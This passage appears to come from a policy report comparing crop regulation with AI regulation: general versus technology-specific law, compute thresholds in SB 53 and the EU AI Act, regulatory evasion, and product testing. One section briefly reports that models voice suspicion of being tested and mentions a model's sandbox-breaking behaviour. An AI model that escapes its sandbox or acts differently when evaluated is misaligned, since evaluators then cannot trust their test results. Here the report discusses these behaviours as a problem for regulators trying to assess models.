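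Calo now emphasizes how people perceive technology. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, an interview with Hendrix (2025) about his book *Law and Technology*, he said that technology is a social fact like religion or race, which both shapes society and is shaped by it. He accepts exceptionalism only about "the perception of its difference and not its actual difference". In his view, people treat new technology as inevitable and as impractical or unwise to regulate, and lawmakers tend to focus on whichever version a company shows them.

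He illustrated this with Nevada's pioneering law on driverless cars, passed in 2011 after Google approached the state. He told Hendrix that legislators had only Google's car in mind and defined a car as driverless if a computer did what a driver would normally do. Makers of luxury cars then noticed that lane correction, adaptive cruise control and self-parking might meet this definition, in which case their existing models would need special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Calo said that Nevada repealed the law within a year and started again, although his 2015 article dates the new definition to 2013. The new definition covers driver-assistance systems only if they let the car drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring it.

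Nevada's first definition was plainly too broad, but the state replaced it with a narrower technology-specific one rather than going back to general law. This is better evidence against hasty drafting than against special rules for driverless cars.

### The case for general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more sceptical of special rules. He argues that the core problems of AI, digital platforms and biotechnology are "not so different" from those the law has long handled. He thinks general rules on negligence, contract, fraud and property are usually enough, and that courts can work out how they apply to new facts.

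One of Dickinson's examples is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery. Under American common law, liability depends on whether the defendant published a defamatory statement with the required degree of fault, not on whether a human wrote it. In 1983 a Georgia court applied this principle to a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, Dickinson writes, an AI developer is liable if a defective design led to the statement, or if the developer learns of the statement and continues to publish it.

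Self-driving cars are a harder case because it may be impossible to trace a crash to a particular mistake. Dickinson still finds several options in existing law. Courts could leave the loss where it falls, on the theory that victims can insure themselves. They could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume it was negligent unless it shows otherwise. They could also follow another scholar's proposal to compare the harm an AI causes with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause doing the same task.

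Dickinson makes three main arguments against writing special rules for AI. The first, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they need to foresee a law's effects, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it emerges only through trial and error. Researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest in the question. A legislature that restricts deceptive AI-generated political adverts has even less idea how much worthwhile parody it will suppress.

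His second argument is that companies often capture the writing of laws meant to control them. The companies have a great deal at stake, while each member of the public stands to lose little. Large technology firms also understand the technology better than legislators do, and can press for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Conko and Miller made a similar accusation against some large agricultural biotechnology companies.

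The third is that special rules remain in force after the conditions that produced them have gone. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 with sophisticated hackers in mind, and later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors could then plausibly argue that an employee who checked personal email at work had broken federal law by exceeding "authorized access". The Supreme Court did not adopt a narrower reading until 2021.

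The history of crop regulation gives this third argument some support, since USDA is again using the version of Part 340 that it tried to replace in 2020. But general laws also become outdated. Dickinson himself notes that Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but video recorders and streaming still caused disputes it had not foreseen. He also writes that biotechnology regulators have had to choose between applying outdated statutes and improvising with guidance documents.

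Dickinson is closer to Calo than he first appears. He accepts that new technology often calls for legal innovation, although he thinks this seldom means changing the substance of the law. Yet one of the tools he recommends, liability for defective products without proof of negligence, was a major change in American law in the mid-twentieth century. The two men disagree mainly about whether courts can adapt the law without new statutes and agencies.

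### What general law leaves out

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, shares some of this scepticism in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. He complains that exceptionalists attribute future abilities to present AI systems and overlook how much existing law covers. He also considers the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI across many sectors, both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. In his view, it imposes the same duties on nearly all systems used in listed high-risk settings, whatever risk they pose in practice, but not on systems outside those settings that can cause similar harm.

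He still wants some rules written for AI, because people may be unable to prove violations of their existing rights. If an AI system rejects a job applicant, for example, discrimination law already applies. But the applicant has to show that the system disadvantages a protected group, and the employer or developer holds most of the evidence. Checking the system's input data may not help, since the system can infer a person's ethnicity from other information. Herbosch also notes that in many contexts an algorithm cannot both treat similar individuals alike and produce equal results across groups, so a developer who reduces one kind of discrimination may increase another.

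Herbosch therefore proposes narrow procedural duties tied to existing law. Developers would have to document how well a system performs, how they tested it and what they did to improve it. Some American states have adopted related rules. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, and California requires employers to test automated decision systems for bias and keep records.

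Courts can already presume negligence when evidence is missing, as Dickinson recommends, but the claimant must show that the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Calo points out that this could be very difficult in a hospital where several robotic systems helped to diagnose and treat a patient. The presumption is also useless to a job applicant who does not know that an AI system was involved.

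The argument for dedicated law is strongest where the harm has not happened yet. A claim for compensation normally requires an injury, and compensation is a poor remedy for a harm too large for the developer to pay for. Herbosch considers documentation and risk monitoring essential for governing more advanced systems. He thinks the AI Act strikes a better balance in its rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can adapt to many tasks. He also approves of New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to keep testing records and inform the authorities about potential risks. Ordinary negligence and fraud law does not give governments this information in advance.

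Herbosch says such duties cost little compared with their benefits. That is plausible for record-keeping. But his conclusion comes from a legal analysis of liability and discrimination law, and crop developers found that supplying data to regulators could become very expensive.

### Novelty as a reason for leniency

People who think a technology is exceptional may want looser rules for it as well as stricter ones, arguing that it is too new, too valuable or too unpredictable for ordinary duties to apply. Section 230, an American precedent, protects online companies from liability for what their users publish but gives offline companies no such protection. Dickinson criticises it for treating similar conduct differently.

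Recent federal proposals have sought to exempt AI from some state regulation and civil liability. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years, with some exceptions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Herbosch argues that such a moratorium would not be neutral, because it would leave people unable to enforce protections the law already gives them. Another federal bill, the RISE Act, would give AI developers immunity from civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers met certain transparency and documentation requirements.

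Luccioni and LaCroix argue that describing AI as an autonomous agent diverts attention from the liability of the companies that build and sell it. In their view, these companies are, or should be, subject to the same laws on negligence, consumer protection and intellectual property as any other company.

There can be good reasons for leniency. Section 230 rested partly on a concern for free speech, since a platform liable for every post would have to police its users constantly. That reason is weaker for a chatbot, whose statements come from the developer's own product. According to Calo, early limits on liability also helped the software industry innovate, but he thought they were possible because only information was at stake.

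Luccioni and LaCroix also go too far in claiming that policies meant to govern AI will necessarily fail if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies. Pesticides are not a unified class of chemicals either, yet governments regulate them according to their purpose. The pair's recommendations are more moderate than this claim. They would apply existing laws to AI products and write new ones for particular uses, as Britain has done in legislation aimed at models that generate child sexual abuse material.

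### Modified crops under the same test

This report applies Calo's test to modified crops, which Calo himself did not do. These crops are exceptional in the weak sense in both the US and the EU, since USDA's Part 340 and the EU's directives single out genetic engineering. Whether they are exceptional in the moderate sense depends on the jurisdiction.

The American government was concerned mainly with the physical risks of GMOs, and judged in 1986 that existing statutes could deal with them. If the goal is safety, the National Academies' later findings on hazards support that judgement.

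The EU wrote new law that also serves people who want to avoid engineered food. They depend on disclosure along the supply chain, which ordinary seed and food law did not guarantee. The new law made authorisation, labelling and traceability compulsory, which is a systematic change. By that standard the same plants were exceptional, so whether a technology is exceptional depends on the values a society wants to preserve as well as on the technology.

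Voluntary labels might have served the purpose without legislation, but whether they are good enough again depends on how much one values choice.

The test becomes circular if one infers a society's values only from the laws it passed. Calo's later method helps here. He told Hendrix that scholars who recommend a legal change should state their normative baseline, such as whether they want to restore the situation before the technology arrived. For AI, the baseline strongly affects whether general law is enough. If the main goal is to compensate injured people, general law can largely do that, perhaps with better records to help claimants prove their cases. Ensuring that public authorities learn about dangerous systems before anyone is hurt requires duties that general law does not impose.

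## What the experience with crops can teach about regulating AI

A law that requires AI developers to tell the authorities about dangerous systems has to specify which systems it covers. Crop regulators also had to decide what would trigger their rules, and many chose the technique used to create the crop. Legislators writing rules for the most advanced AI have often chosen the amount of computation used in training.

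### Does training compute track the risk?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts its training data better. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations.

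That is just over the threshold in SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation (general-purpose) model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward the outputs they want. Companies that train such models must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is a risk of death or serious injury.

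The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, combines a process-based trigger with a product-based one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

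Training compute is a better guide to an AI model's risk than the use of recombinant DNA was to a crop's. The National Academies' committees found that the technique alone did not predict harm, whereas more compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more damage if misused. But the relationship between compute and capability holds only while training methods stay the same, because better methods give developers more capability from each operation.

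Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" means the strongest models could have used more. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but the models below the threshold would still not count as frontier models.

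Two hypothetical general-purpose models, Heron and Wren, show how a threshold can go wrong. Heron's developer used old methods, while Wren's developer used methods ten times as efficient.

| | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute needed for the same ability with old methods | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Dangerous abilities | None found | Finds serious flaws in widely used software |
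| Frontier model under SB 53? | Yes | No |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes | Yes |

California's threshold covers Heron but misses Wren, so it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The EU's lower threshold covers both models. If methods improved tenfold again, a model as capable as Wren would need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold, and the Commission would have to designate it based on its capabilities. Lowering the threshold instead would bring in many more models like Heron.

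Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make the same complaint about compute thresholds. They worry that a threshold could miss misinformation bots, which need little compute, and cover harmless climate models, which need a lot. The objection about climate models applies only to a rule based on compute alone, since SB 53 and the EU threshold are limited to general models.

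How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires once its trigger is met. In California, Heron's developer would mostly have to write and publish documents. An engineered crop that meets the EU's trigger needs full authorisation. Over-inclusion is therefore a smaller problem for SB 53 than for the EU's crop law, and the bigger worry for SB 53 is under-inclusion. In the statute's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

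Developers are looking for a better measure than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike compute, loss would reflect Wren's better methods, because it depends on what the training achieved. But as Kaplan notes, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

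The EU's limit of 20 nucleotides for lightly regulated edited plants is also a proxy for risk, but it is easier to verify than a compute threshold because a laboratory can count the changes in a finished plant. For compute, officials depend on the developer's records, since they can't determine the number of operations used in training by inspecting the finished model.

### Do developers evade the rule?

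Wang and colleagues use crops as a warning about technology-specific law. They say EU legislation targeted recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which can produce the same commercial traits and may be as risky or riskier. They draw on Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, whose *Perverse Innovation* (2015) uses its title phrase to mean ingenuity aimed at avoiding a regulation rather than complying with it. Burk writes that some mutagenic crops had to be taken off the market because they contained raised levels of natural toxins.

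The evidence that EU law caused the shift to mutagenesis is weak. Breeders had been using mutagenesis for more than forty years when the EU first legislated in 1990. Burk's essay gives no figures for mutagenic varieties before and after that date, and doesn't compare the EU with countries that had different rules. Canada is a rough check, because its trait-based rules give mutagenesis no advantage. In 1995, a developer there still brought forward a herbicide-tolerant canola made by chemical mutagenesis. The developer may have been thinking of export markets, but it was not avoiding a Canadian rule on recombinant DNA.

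The law probably affected which varieties companies sold in Europe. In 2018 all the herbicide-tolerant varieties in the EU's seed catalogue came from mutagenesis, while farmers in North America were growing large areas of tolerant crops made with recombinant DNA. But European shoppers avoided genetically modified food, as Burk himself says, so seed companies may have avoided recombinant DNA for commercial reasons. "Loophole" is also an odd word for an exemption that legislators deliberately wrote into the law.

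AI developers could respond to a trigger much faster than plant breeders can. Breeding a new variety takes years, whereas a company can plan a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies can also move models across borders far more easily than breeders can move seed. Wang and colleagues cite research predicting that some companies will exploit the territorial limits of the AI Act.

Still, nothing in Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it kept its models under 10²⁶ operations to avoid SB 53. Saving money is reason enough to train efficiently. Gene editing is a closer parallel than mutagenesis. Scientists developed it because it was useful, and it made the definitions of 1990 and 2001 outdated without anyone trying to evade them. A legislature that looks only for deliberate evasion will miss cases where its definitions no longer fit the technology.

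Regular revision is the obvious answer, but the experience with crops shows that it can fail. USDA took more than three decades to fully rewrite Part 340, and a court then struck down the rewrite. Some AI laws provide for updates. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold without a new act of the European Parliament and Council. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would still have to adopt them.

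Burk suggests borrowing from patent law. A competitor may "invent around" a patent, but under the doctrine of equivalents, a product that replaces part of the invention with a known substitute can still infringe. A regulator could likewise apply a rule to developers who make trivial changes to avoid it, and exempt only real innovation. This might deal with a developer that splits one training run between two companies. It would not help with Wren, a more dangerous model that escapes the rule because its developer has made a real technical advance.

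### Can regulators test the finished product?

Researchers can compare a new maize plant with a conventional relative grown beside it. Reviewers also know roughly what will happen to the plant, since farmers will grow it and people or animals will eat it.

AI built for one task can be tested in a similar way. The developer of a system that predicts loan defaults can leave some past loans out of the training data, then compare the system's predictions for those loans with whether the borrowers repaid. According to Wang and colleagues, such tests have an obvious target, can cover the situations in which people will use the system, and can be repeated by other evaluators.

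General-purpose models have no defined task, so these strengths largely disappear. Evaluators instead use sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but scores on these are often a poor guide to performance in real work. Results also change with the user's instructions and with fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing a model apart from its use cannot adequately reveal concrete harms. They therefore criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

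For some hazards, regulators can learn something important by testing an AI model, whoever deploys it later. One example is finding that a model gives workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A reassuring result is harder to interpret than a measurement of a toxin in maize, because a model's answers depend on how the evaluators word their questions, and they may have asked in the wrong way.

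Testing is also becoming harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Unlike crops, models can also voice suspicion that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that this Anthropic model did so more often than other recent Claude models, which the company says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

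The weaker the final test, the more it helps to know how a developer made the model. An inspector who learns that the training data contained the test questions should discount a high score. If the developer trained the model to stop mentioning tests, an inspector can infer little from the fact that it doesn't mention them. Better laboratory screening is making a crop's breeding method less informative, but a model's history may be getting more informative.

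This is an argument for inspecting how models are trained, which does not need a compute threshold. A legislature could select models by measured ability or number of users and demand their training records. California may move in this direction. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

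### Changes after release

Other companies can alter a general-purpose model after its release, sometimes without the original developer knowing. American product liability law normally holds the supplier of a component responsible only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. This rule works for a tyre on a car, but fine-tuning changes the component itself. Wang and colleagues expect courts to spend much time and money working out which company's changes led to an injury. An approved crop changes less, although breeders cross its engineered trait into other varieties.

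Once USDA had deregulated a crop, it had no power to require monitoring for resistant weeds. An AI regulator whose powers ended when a model was released would be in a worse position, because models have more uses than crops and people keep finding new ones.

American laws have begun to cover the period after an AI model is released, mainly by regulating its original developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. RAISE requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can respond to an incident by changing or withdrawing the model. But if it has published the model's parameters, it cannot recall the downloaded copies, much as a farmer cannot recall pollen that has reached wild plants.

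### When is a technology-specific rule justified?

Wang and colleagues would normally regulate what people do with AI and the consequences. This is close to Dickinson's preference for general law, but they accept rules based on technical features as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and it is attributable to the technology and how it is configured.
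- The benefits of the rule outweigh its potential harms.

One of their examples is fake sexual imagery of real people, which they think might justify requiring filters in image generators. The EU has since gone further and banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

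Apps made to undress people in pictures without their consent clearly meet the condition on risk. The harm to victims is severe and well documented, and although people could already fake such pictures by hand, AI lets anyone do it in seconds. The balance of benefits and harms also favours a ban, since these apps have little legitimate use. The balance is closer for a general image generator, where a crude filter might also block medical or artistic pictures.

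It is less certain whether general law is impractical. A victim can seek a takedown or damages, but by then others may have copied the image, and the person who made it may be anonymous. However, a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and publishing such images without consent, where serious harm is likely. They have until June 2027 to comply, so the EU adopted the ban before anyone could show that the criminal law had failed. The ban can still be defended, because the offence in the directive requires publication, while a ban on the app can stop the image from being made.

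Requiring that general law be "demonstrably" inadequate is also a demanding test for graver risks. If inadequacy can be shown only after a catastrophe, the test would block the rules meant to prevent one. Wang and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they accept preventive rules for nuclear power and think that catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI may need them too.

The nudification ban resembles the EU's special treatment of herbicide-tolerant edited plants. Each rule targets a function but applies only to some ways of achieving it. The ban leaves out pictures faked by hand, and the plant rule leaves out tolerance from chemical mutagenesis. Treating the methods differently makes sense for images because AI has made the harm much faster and easier to inflict. It makes less sense for plants, where the risk of resistant weeds is the same however the tolerance was produced.

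### Australia's gene-technology law as a model for AI

Crop law can also be used to argue for stricter regulation of AI. Yusoff (2025), in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, urges Australia to learn from its own Gene Technology Act 2000 instead of mainly copying the EU's AI Act. He writes about AI in health care, from diagnostic tools to health insurance pricing.

The Australian Act has a process trigger. It prohibits making, breeding, supplying or possessing a GMO unless the activity falls into one of four streams: licensed, exempt, notifiable low-risk or emergency. An independent regulator assesses the risks, and the risk analysis never takes economic benefit into account. Yusoff presents the trigger as preventive and predictable, which he thinks suits a fast-moving technology whose risks nobody can yet specify. He contrasts this with the AI Act, which he says leaves providers of high-risk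 systems to manage the risks themselves and gives the public little say.

He makes a stronger case for the regulator than for the definition that triggers regulation. Australia's legislators defined gene technology as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material" so that the law would not become outdated. But the regulations exclude mutagenesis by chemicals and radiation, and in 2019 the government also excluded some simple gene edits. With a broad definition, Australia still had to decide which techniques to regulate, a question that has troubled the EU.

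An independent assessor does not depend on a process trigger, and it would suit many of the systems Yusoff has in mind. A tool that detects a particular disease in scans has a defined task, so officials could test it on cases with known diagnoses. Here his proposal fits well with what Wang and colleagues say about evaluation. They differ more over how to treat benefits. Wang and colleagues want regulators to weigh what a technology-specific rule gains against what it may lose, while Yusoff admires a risk analysis that leaves benefits out. Leaving them out is easier to defend for a herbicide-tolerant crop than for a diagnostic tool, because a long wait for a tool that works can also harm patients.
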